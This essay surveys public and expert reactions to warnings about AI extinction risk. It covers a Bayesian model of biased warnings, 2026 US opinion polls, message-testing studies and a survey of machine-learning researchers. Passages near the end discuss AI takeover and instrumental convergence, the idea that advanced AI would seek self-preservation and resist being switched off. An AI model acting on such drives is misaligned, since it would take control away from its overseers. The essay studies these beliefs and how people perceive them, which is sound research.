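| 0.5 | 1.7 | 16% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 11% |
| 1 | 1 | 10% |

If 100 of 1,000 possible dangers were real, an unbiased source would warn of 90 real dangers and 90 unreal ones, so half its warnings would be right. A source with a bias of 0.5 would warn of 95 real dangers and 495 unreal ones, so only 16% of its warnings would be right.

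A bias of just 0.1 cuts the ratio almost in half, and greater skill cannot make up for bias. A warning from a source with perfect skill but a bias of 0.5 would raise belief to only 18%. An expert whom people suspect of always giving warnings therefore gains little by presenting better qualifications.

But distrust of a source never justifies lowering belief below where it started. The bottom row describes a source that always warns, so its warning leaves the listener at 10%. A person who says "they would say that anyway" has a reason to ignore the warning and stay at 10%, but that gives them no reason to become more confident that the danger is unreal and drop to 2%.

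The direction of the bias matters as much as its size. Suppose that a source has a probability $b$ of offering reassurance whatever the evidence, as a company might when its own product is under suspicion. It then gives a warning only when it goes by the evidence, so the ratio is

$$\frac{(1-b)a}{(1-b)(1-a)} = \frac{a}{1-a} = 9$$

The bias cancels out, and the warning raises belief to 50% however large $b$ is. This makes precise the old finding that speakers are more persuasive when they argue against their own interest. It also shows why people disagree sharply about warnings from AI companies. If the companies' interests favour reassurance, a warning keeps its ratio of 9, but if alarm attracts investors, the ratio could be close to 1.

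### Learning about the source

Listeners rarely know how biased a source is, and a warning gives them evidence about that too. Suppose that someone thinks there is an even chance that a source always gives warnings, and otherwise takes it to be unbiased with a skill of 0.9. An unbiased source would give a warning 18% of the time, because it would correctly report nine-tenths of the 10% of dangers that are real and mistakenly report a tenth of the 90% that are not. The probability that the source always gives warnings is now

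$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.18} \approx 85\%$$

The warning has raised the listener's belief in the danger from 10% to 16%, and their belief that the source always gives warnings from 50% to 85%, so they have learned more about the source than about the danger. People in earlier experiments who trusted a source less after an unlikely claim may have reasoned the same way.

A second warning from the same source adds very little, even if the source has examined the danger afresh. Belief rises only from 16% to just under 17%, and the listener becomes about 92% sure that the source always warns. A second warning from an unconnected source, about which the listener has the same doubts, raises belief to 25%. Someone who wants to convince a distrustful audience should therefore look for people with different interests who have reached the same conclusion independently.

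### What a consensus reveals about scientists

In *Learning from and about scientists*, Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) tested whether people reason this way about climate scientists. They surveyed 2,545 Americans, 847 of whom received information only about consensus. Participants imagined that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans are changing the climate. At each level, they rated how likely that claim was to be true and how skilled and biased the scientists were. The researchers defined skill and bias much as in the model.

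In the group of 847, belief rose by 0.24 points on a 100-point scale for every extra percentage point of consensus, or about 12 points between the lowest level of consensus and the highest. The perceived skill of the scientists who agreed with the consensus also rose, by 0.15 points for each extra percentage point, and their perceived bias rose by 0.11.

When nearly all scientists agree, people can reasonably think both better and worse of them. If 100 scientists each had a 90% chance of being right and worked independently, about 90 of them should agree. The chance that 99 or more would be right is about one in 3,000. Someone who sees that much agreement should therefore suspect either that the scientists are more skilled than previously thought or that something other than the evidence has made them agree.

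This may be why the last step seemed to backfire. When the imagined consensus rose from 97% to 99%, belief in human-caused climate change fell for 54% of participants. But people don't give precise ratings on a 100-point scale, so close to half of the ratings would have fallen through random variation even if the extra two percentage points of consensus had made no difference. The figure is better evidence that the step had no effect on average than that unanimity makes most people suspicious. Over the whole range of consensus, about a quarter of participants became less convinced as agreement rose.

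People's views of the scientists explained only 12% of the variation in these reactions, and their own politics, age and education explained 7%. Those who took a higher consensus as a sign of the scientists' skill usually became more convinced of climate change. Changes in how people saw the scientists accounted for 40% of the effect of consensus on belief in one further sample and 9% in another, so it is uncertain how much these changes matter.

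The researchers also tried to improve people's opinion of climate scientists directly. Some participants read a paragraph on the long history and foundations of climate science. This made the scientists who agreed with the consensus seem more skilled, and it raised belief in human-caused climate change by 2.4 points (95% interval 0.4 to 4.4) at any given level of consensus. Others read about how scientific institutions limit bias, which had no clear effect on belief. Neither paragraph much changed how biased people thought scientists were. According to the model, seeing scientists as more skilled does little to raise belief while a listener still suspects bias, which may be one reason the gain from the history paragraph was small.

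### When the same warning drives people apart

Two people who both follow Bayes' rule can start with the same estimate of a danger, hear the same warning, and end up disagreeing. Suppose both give the danger a 10% chance and hear a warning from a source with a skill of 0.9. One thinks the source has no bias and moves to 50%, while the other puts its bias at 0.9 and moves to 11%. They now disagree by 39 percentage points, although neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

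Two people can also change their beliefs in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence, which psychologists have often treated as a sign of irrationality. Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp (2014) showed in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that whether it is irrational depends on what else the people believe. If they agree about how probable the evidence would be under each hypothesis, it should move their beliefs in the same direction. If they disagree, for instance because they have different beliefs about the source, it can reasonably strengthen one person's belief and weaken the other's. The paper also reports an experiment in which people tended to change their beliefs in the directions this analysis predicts.

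A warning from an AI company could raise one listener's belief in a danger and lower another's. Both listeners start out thinking the danger is 10% likely to be real. The first thinks the company would publish the warning with a probability of 60% if the danger were real and 20% if it were not. The warning is then three times as likely if the danger is real, so belief rises to 25%. The second thinks companies keep quiet about real dangers and talk of catastrophe when their products disappoint, and puts the probabilities at 20% and 40%. The warning is then half as likely if the danger is real, so belief falls to about 5%. The second listener is assuming that a warning is more likely when there is no danger. That is a much stronger claim about how the company behaves than discounting the warning for bias requires, and it needs evidence of its own.

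Disagreement about one danger can lead to disagreement about others. Suppose two listeners both think there is a 50% chance that a source always gives warnings, but the first thinks a particular danger is 10% likely and the second thinks it is 90% likely. After the source warns of that danger, the first becomes 85% sure that it always gives warnings, as before. The second becomes only 55% sure, because an unbiased source would probably have given the same warning. If the source then warns of an unrelated danger that both consider 10% likely, the first listener raises that estimate to about 11% and the second to about 15%. After many such warnings, with no clear outcome to show who was right, they could hold very different views of the source even if both had reasoned carefully.

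People can therefore polarise over a warning without either side defending itself against it. They can also polarise because they prefer different conclusions, so polarisation does not show that both sides are reasonable.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, a warning is a "yes" with no reasons attached. The formula therefore fits an expert's personal estimate of extinction risk much better than it fits an experiment that other laboratories can repeat.

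It also assumes that listeners have some basis for choosing $a$ and $b$. They can judge a weather forecaster by thousands of past forecasts, but nobody has a record of predicting dangers that have never occurred. Listeners have to estimate $a$ and $b$ from the speaker's performance on other questions, or fall back on shared values and other impressions. Two sensible people could easily rate the same expert's skill at 0.6 and 0.9.

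Several sources are also less independent than they look. Ten researchers who trained together and read the same papers may share the same mistake, so multiplying their ten likelihood ratios would greatly overstate the strength of the evidence. Listeners can also make the opposite error and treat a whole profession as a single biased source, although its members disagree about most things.

The calculation gives a degree of belief, and whether to act on it also depends on how the cost of a precaution compares with the loss it would prevent. By the same calculation as for storm warnings, a rise in belief from 10% to 16% could justify a precaution that costs 12% of that loss, even though the rise seems too small to count as persuasion.

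Most importantly, people can apply the formula correctly to numbers they chose for a bad reason. Someone who does not want to give up flying can assume that climate scientists have a bias of 0.9 and then do the rest of the arithmetic perfectly. The defence lies in the choice of 0.9, and the later steps don't reveal it. Asking people about a source's bias after they have heard its warning doesn't help much, because an unlikely warning is a legitimate reason to raise their estimate of its bias. Researchers would do better to vary at random how unwelcome the warning is, as in other tests for a defence, while keeping it equally plausible.

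## How the public has responded to warnings about AI

Psychologists have mostly studied warnings about dangers that people can picture. Nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities before the campaigns against them began, pandemics have killed millions, and scientists can measure how much the climate has warmed. AI has not yet caused a catastrophe on that scale. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) points out that anti-nuclear campaigners in the 1950s and 1960s remembered the Second World War, whereas nobody has lived through anything like an AI takeover.

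Experts also disagree about AI far more than climate scientists disagree about the cause of global warming. Geoffrey Hinton and Senén Barro, for example, disagree about whether extinction is a realistic possibility. Someone who doubts that AI could kill everyone can therefore find experts who agree, which makes it harder to tell whether their doubt is defensive or reasoned.

Some of the best-known warnings about AI come from companies that sell it, and much of the public uses it. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 72% of American adults had used at least one major AI tool by the summer of 2026, up from 50% in November 2024, and 27% used AI every day.

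As with nuclear war, one person can do very little about the danger from AI. But most proposals to reduce it would place the direct cost on AI companies, whereas a carbon tax raises everyone's bills. Most people therefore have less reason to dislike the remedy, and so less reason to doubt the danger, than they do with climate change.

### What people told pollsters in autumn 2026

Several organisations polled Americans in the weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, conducted online on 13–15 September, 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate (Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Another 22% saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026).

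Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 38% of adults were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

In an earlier poll, the American magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, and 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) discusses the results.

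| What people said | Share | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| They were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac, September |
| There was at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% | Politico, September |
| Humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% | The Argument, May–June |

Some of the drop from 73% to 27% may reflect the date or the sample, but much of it probably comes from the wording. People can be concerned about something they consider unlikely, such as a house fire. Even "almost certain" is ambiguous in the Politico poll, because someone may be almost certain that AI *could* destroy humanity without expecting it to.

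People who fear for human survival don't all have the same danger in mind. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing harm. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, work mainly on the second danger. A headline that 73% of the public shares their concern therefore overstates how much the public agrees with them.

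Still, at most about a quarter of Americans rejected the warnings outright in either September poll, and some of them will have had good reasons.

### Did the September warnings change anyone's mind?

Coxon's post reached a great many people, but public opinion seems to have moved little, judging by the few questions that pollsters had also asked earlier in the year. In February 2026, 63% of American adults thought AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In late September, 64% of the 2,140 adults polled by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC thought it was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

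The two results are not strictly comparable, because 16% of people in Pew's survey were unsure, while nearly everyone in the later poll picked an answer. This difference could hide a real change in opinion. But Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the answers hardly differed. In September, 53% expected more harm.

Poll results also barely changed after the nuclear war film *The Day After*, possibly for the same reason. Many Americans were worried about AI long before September 2026, and a warning cannot do much to change the beliefs of people who already agree with it. It may make them think about the subject more often, but none of these questions measured that.

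People did say they wanted more done to make AI safe. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Offered four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, nearly three in four said technology companies were doing too little to prevent harm (International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026)).

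Support for slowing AI development falls when the question mentions a downside that people care about. In a Politico poll, only 48% said AI was already "good enough" and development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% said it should continue because advanced AI could bring large benefits. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that people were split on whether slowing down was acceptable when the poll raised the possibility of falling behind other countries, including China. People who opposed slowing down may still have thought the risk was real, but judged that letting China lead would be worse.

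### Concern without priority

The 27% of voters who thought extinction likely did not treat AI as an urgent political issue. Only 6% of all voters in The Argument's poll named it as one of their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction likely without doing so. That leaves about 2% who did both, which is about 7% of those who thought extinction likely:

$$\frac{27 - 25}{27} \approx 7\%$$

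About 5% of everyone else named AI. Both figures are approximate because of rounding, but expecting AI to end humanity seems to have made almost no difference to whether voters ranked it highly.

This looks like what Cohen called implicatory denial, in which people accept a fact but not what follows from it. Jain's title says that these voters "don't care". But there are at least three other explanations, none of which requires people to be defending themselves.

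The question set no date, so a voter who expects AI to end humanity in 300 years can sensibly put this year's rent first. Voters could also name only two issues, so the answers do not show how high AI ranked for those who left it out.

Another possibility is that people say extinction is likely because telling a pollster so has no consequences for them. Some respondents may never have thought about the question before and may have given the answer that came to mind. If so, it would be a mistake to treat the 27% as firm believers whose inaction needs explaining.

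People may also believe they can do nothing about the risks of AI. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, feared losing his job to self-driving trucks and brought up the *Terminator* films. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow and heavily regulated development, yet most expected superhuman AI to be built. In Witte's model, these people perceive a serious threat and have little confidence in the remedy.

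The polls did not include an experiment to separate helplessness from indifference, but researchers could run one by telling a random half of a sample about times when public pressure changed technology policy. If that half then ranked AI higher than the other half did, helplessness would explain part of the gap.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on two surveys of roughly 1,300 Americans, most of whom answered both. Between the spring and summer of 2026, opposition to new data centres (the large buildings that house AI computers) in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country did not rise over the same period (42% and then 39%, a difference well within the margin of error).

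Residents can object to a data centre at a council meeting but have no easy way to object to superintelligence, so this contrast fits the idea that people engage with the parts of a problem they can influence. But the survey asked about opinions, not attendance at meetings, and someone might oppose a data centre only because it could raise electricity bills.

Jain and his colleagues at The Argument think the danger will stay theoretical for most voters until it affects their lives. They found that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but supported one in software engineering and manufacturing, which they describe as the two most exposed to AI. They also noted that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights in the United States, was unpopular in advance, but polls did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until it happened. If AI follows the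 same course, present rankings are a poor guide to what voters would do after a serious accident. However, some people are warning about an accident that nobody would survive, which would leave voters no chance to respond.

### Do people who use AI play down the danger?

If AI users react to warnings the way the women who consumed a lot of caffeine did in Kunda's experiment, we would expect heavy users of AI to worry about it less than light users do.

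The Rutgers survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026 found little sign that people who use AI daily worry about it less than Americans overall. Half of all Americans described themselves as worried about AI, as did 48% of daily users.

The Annenberg survey found the opposite pattern. In the summer, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative effect on the country over ten years, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. Motivated reasoning could explain this, but it could equally be that people who dislike AI avoid it, or that people who use it a lot have found it helpful and generalise from that.

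Other results make it less likely that heavy users are simply being defensive. They were as pessimistic as non-users about privacy (69% and 68% expected harm), and 63% of them thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71% of non-users. Younger adults also used AI more often than older adults but were more pessimistic about its effect on the country. Among adults under 30, 37% used AI often and 47% expected a negative effect, compared with 21% and 30% of those aged 65 and over. Neither survey asked about extinction in these questions, so heavy users might still be defensive about that.

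Using AI does not seem to make people better equipped to judge the warnings either. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works. When asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, these users got 49% right, compared with 48% for the whole sample. Random guessing would give 50%, although the comparison is unfair if people could answer that they did not know.

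### Do people think the warnings are sincere?

In a Politico poll, about half of Americans said that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it. Another 26% said such statements are marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important, and the remaining quarter or so chose neither. The marketing explanation is therefore much more common among commentators than among the public.

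The published figures do not show whether the 26% who saw the warnings as marketing were the same people as the 22% who saw little or no risk. Some people may think that a company is exploiting a real danger, and others may think that its leaders are sincere but wrong.

Half the public believes the leaders of AI companies are sincere, but far fewer people trust them. Quinnipiac found that 24% had a lot of trust or some trust in them, 29% had not much, and 45% had none. In May, CBS News (2026) had asked 2,064 adults why AI companies were encouraging people to use AI.

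| Aim that people could attribute to the companies | Said yes |
|---|---|
| Give themselves more power | 78% |
| Replace human workers with AI | 78% |
| Make scientific and medical advancements | 71% |
| Make tasks easier for people to do | 68% |

The shares who said yes to power and to scientific progress add up to 149%, so at least 49% must have said yes to both. Many Americans evidently think companies want several things at once, some of them good, and do not sort companies into honest and dishonest ones.

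This helps explain how people who distrust the companies can still accept their warnings. Someone who thinks a company wants power may expect it to hide its products' faults, and would then have reason to take an admission of danger seriously. In the model of a biased source, a bias towards reassurance does not weaken a warning. Distrust can also be a reason to worry about AI, since the companies would be in charge of it. Some people may have got their fears from films and give no weight to what executives say. The polls cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because no poll varied who gave the warning.

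Most research on trust in scientists has covered scientists in general or climate scientists. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* compared both with AI scientists, using a national panel surveyed between 2023 and 2025. The panel rated each group on its credibility, prudence, lack of bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and the benefits of its work. AI scientists received the lowest ratings overall because the panel saw them as less prudent, and specifically because it believed AI science is causing unintended consequences.

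People fault AI researchers more for carelessness than for ignorance or dishonesty. This is awkward for researchers who want to warn the public, because saying that their own field may cause a catastrophe confirms the criticism. But a reputation for carelessness doesn't make the warning less believable, since someone who thinks AI researchers are reckless already accepts part of it.

Americans seem to prefer messengers and decision-makers other than AI companies. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine how advanced AI develops, people ranked the companies building it fourth, behind international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations. The question was about authority, though, and people may believe a company's warning while thinking it should not have the final decision.

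### Which messages do people prefer?

The Seismic Foundation wants to mobilise the public to demand action on AI risk. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work there, argue that it should avoid talking about extinction. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

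They used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each participant answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages chosen at random, and the participant picked the most and the least compelling. A simple way to score a message is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{times picked as most compelling} - \text{times picked as least compelling}}{\text{times shown}}$$

Of the six themes, jobs scored highest, and children also scored very well. Existential risk came last overall. It ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

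Many people give every message a high rating, so making them choose between messages has an advantage over asking them to rate each one. But their choices show only which messages they prefer. Every question produces one "most" and one "least", so some messages must score below zero even if all 18 would move people to act. If the best message would persuade 30% of readers to sign a petition and the worst would persuade 25%, readers might still consistently rank the worst one last. The test had no control group that read no message, so it cannot show whether the extinction messages had no effect, a small effect or a harmful one.

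Participants were also predicting what would move them, which people do badly. In the 63-country climate study, the gloomy message was the most effective at getting people to share information, but it reduced the number of trees they planted. Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. Much of the low score for mental health came from one statement, in which a speaker said AI had been a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that statement, the theme's average was about zero. A differently worded message about extinction might likewise have done better.

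The result is still useful for choosing the theme of a single leaflet, because it compares themes under equal conditions and the ranking was fairly stable across age groups and between voters for different candidates. People can also connect concerns about jobs and children more easily with their own lives. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when they rose after news reports about young people who had died by suicide after conversations with chatbots. The well-known 2023 statement on extinction risk produced no comparable rise.

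However, the researchers' own focus groups give a reason to doubt their advice. People cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A compelling message about jobs can therefore lead people to retrain instead of seeking political change. Even if a campaign does change policy, one about jobs may produce retraining schemes and one about children may produce age limits, neither of which would do much to keep a very capable system under human control. Trippenbach and colleagues expect concern about everyday harms to make AI a more important political issue and so lead to broader rules, but their test did not examine this step.

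### Does fear of death explain the low score?

Trippenbach and colleagues use terror management theory as their main explanation for why messages about extinction do poorly. They argue that a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" reminds people of their own death, and that most people will then actively dismiss it. They suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with such a message.

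This argument puts far too much weight on the theory. Large replications have failed to find that reminders of death make people defend their worldview, and the little evidence on extinction specifically is mixed. The message test also didn't measure dismissal, because a participant who picked a message about jobs over one about extinction may have believed both. And the idea that people are inherently unable to take warnings of extinction seriously is hard to reconcile with the polls of 2026, in which most Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity.

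Their second explanation, exponential growth bias, has better support from experiments. People who expect steady progress will find a scenario of rapidly accelerating AI far-fetched. In March 2026 a slight majority of Americans said that AI was developing faster than they had expected, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), as one would expect if people tend to underestimate such growth. But experts have been surprised too, and nobody has shown that correcting the bias makes people take extinction more seriously. An experiment like the one on coronavirus cases, in which people work out the growth step by step, could test this.

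The third explanation is that people engage more easily with information that relates to themselves. It fits the results best, and it explains why jobs and children scored high without assuming that anyone fears the alternative.

Trippenbach and colleagues cite *The Day After* as a film that drew attention to an issue, and argue that it could do so because nuclear war was close to people's experience. This is compatible with the polls that barely moved, since a film can get people talking about a danger without changing what they think of it.

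### A talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what people believed before and after they heard the full case that AI could cause human extinction. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, for instance that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

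Attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", assuming companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, such as 20–40%. Of about 180 people in the room, 89 answered both before and after the event.

The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people gave the same answer twice, while 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it. How much people changed their estimates depended on how much they already knew.

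| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

None of the newcomers lowered their estimates, although they should have been the most likely to do so if the thought of everyone dying made people dismiss the message. The pattern is closer to what we would expect if people were weighing evidence. Those who had heard only a little about the arguments beforehand changed their estimates the most, while those who already knew a great deal changed them little. The last row includes only two people, so it tells us almost nothing about experts.

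The audience was very unusual, however. People inclined to avoid the subject would not have attended, and 93% of the audience agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement, while only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024.

People who disliked the argument may also have left early or not bothered with the second survey. Of the 129 people who answered before the event, 40 gave no answer afterwards that Kestin and Soares could match to their first. If most of these people were unconvinced, the true change was smaller than the measured one. No comparison group heard a talk on another subject, or heard an equally skilled sceptic speak for as long. Some attendees may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, though the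 survey was anonymous. Soares was both the speaker and one of the two people who analysed the results.

The Harvard study and the message test conflict less than they seem to. The Harvard study measured people's beliefs after an hour of argument, whereas participants in the message test were given a sentence and asked what would make them act. An hour of explanation may make extinction believable to people willing to listen, while a sentence about jobs works better with everyone else.

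### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other concerns?

Critics such as Kayser-Bril fear that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim by showing participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or described its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe did not reduce concern about present harms. On the whole, participants were considerably more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

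Because participants were randomly assigned, the experiment is good evidence that reading about extinction does not immediately displace other worries. It is weaker evidence about what years of coverage might do. A newspaper has limited space, so an article about superintelligence may replace one about facial recognition without readers knowing.

Polls from September 2026 give some evidence that worrying about one danger from AI does not stop people from worrying about others, though their concern may still be shallow. The polls followed weeks of heavy coverage of the risk of extinction. In the one that Ortutay and Sanders report, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Most also wanted to limit harm to the environment.

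### Has AI become a party issue?

The panel study of AI scientists also found that AI was much less political than climate change. Between 2023 and 2025, Americans' ideology and the media they followed predicted their views of climate science, and of science in general, substantially better than their views of AI. Ideology also explained less of the variation in support for federal funding for AI.

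By September 2026, President Trump was dismissing warnings of extinction and opposing a slowdown, which gave Republicans a position to follow. In a YouGov poll that month, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports a survey from the same month on whether 1,007 likely voters put safety or innovation first.

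| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% | About 25 | Ortutay and Sanders |
| The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 | YouGov |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Development should pause | 58% (Harris voters) | 44% (Trump voters) | 14 | The Express Tribune |
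| There is at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) | 10 | The Express Tribune |
| Safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 | *Trump and AI* |
| AI needs strict regulation | 62% | 57% | 5 | Rutgers |

The size of the gap depends heavily on the question. Democrats were 22 points more likely to say that the government had done too little, but only five points more likely to want strict regulation. One likely reason is that the first question prompts people to judge the Trump administration. The two results come from different surveys, so differences between the samples may also contribute.

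Democrats and Republicans have fairly similar views on extinction itself. The table shows a ten-point gap, but Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to call the destruction of humanity "almost certain". The gap over "very serious" risks may be larger because it also reflects views on AI's many other risks. In the Annenberg survey, for instance, 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to harm the environment.

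Some of the disagreement is about priorities rather than facts. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to stress economic growth and competition with China. A voter with those priorities could accept the same estimate of the danger as a Democrat and still oppose a pause. Identity-protective cognition would instead mean that Republicans judge the evidence to be weaker because their party does. The polls recorded opinions but did not test how people judged evidence, so they cannot show whether this happens.

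Republicans have not simply adopted Trump's view of AI. In the survey of likely voters, 77% of them approved of his job performance, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% were unsure. Most of them put safety first, even though he has emphasised growth and technological progress. Some might not see a conflict, since 28% thought he put safety first too. Many voters also have no clear party position to defend. About four in ten Americans told the Associated Press and NORC that they trusted neither party on AI.

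Most of the polls asked new questions, so it is harder to tell whether the parties are moving apart. The Annenberg surveys repeated their questions and found no widening between spring and summer 2026. The gap between the parties went from 24 points to 22 on regulation, and from 18 to 15 on local data centres.

In the Rutgers surveys, which go back further, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident in late 2024 that AI would act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026, confidence had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans, while barely changing in the country as a whole. In between, the presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican. People may have been judging, reasonably, who would control the technology, or they may have been taking cues from their leaders. The surveys used volunteers from online panels, weighted to resemble the population,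 so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. But a swing of about 11 points in each party in under two years suggests that low politicisation may not last.

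## How AI researchers respond to warnings about their own field

AI researchers can often check technical claims about AI, which most people who answer polls about it cannot, so they have less need to judge a warning by the motives of whoever gives it. But they also have more to lose if the warning is true, as the heavy coffee drinkers in Kunda's experiment did. Their salaries, their standing among colleagues and their sense of doing something worthwhile all depend on a field that, according to the warning, may be heading for catastrophe.

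### A survey of 111 experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Most were academics. Judging by the published percentages, about 14 worked in industry and about eight in AI safety. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some statements concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

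| Statement | Agreed (everyone) | Average: safety researchers | Average: academics | Average: industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
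| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The answers formed two loose clusters. People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals also tended to think catastrophic risks are overstated and that an off switch will always work. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. People with the opposing view, of AI as an uncontrollable agent, expected AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe.

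Many people did not fit neatly into either cluster. The share who thought researchers should be concerned (77%) and the share who thought the risks are overstated (43%) add up to 120%, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, because someone can think talk of nuclear meltdowns is exaggerated and still want reactor designers to worry about them.

Only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed took part, so the 77% represents at most about 85 people, or 8% of those contacted. Field acknowledges that researchers who already cared about AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

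### Does unfamiliarity cause scepticism?

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain terms. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any task. It is one of the main arguments for expecting advanced AI to resist human control, yet 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated. Field suggests much of the scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than disagreeing with it.

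The correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Part of the correlation may come from the handful of safety researchers, who presumably know the term from their jobs. If eight of them scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, that alone would produce a correlation between −0.15 and −0.2.

Even a strong correlation between knowing the argument and worrying about AI would not show which causes the other. Learning the argument may make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about AI safety and pick up its vocabulary. Having worried colleagues could lead to both. A sceptic could use the same reasoning to conclude that alarm comes from ignorance of how the systems work, because the most concerned participants knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than the others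 did.

Researchers can also accept an idea without knowing the term for it. 51% expected drives for self-preservation to emerge, so at least 14% of the sample must have expected this without being familiar with the term "instrumental convergence".

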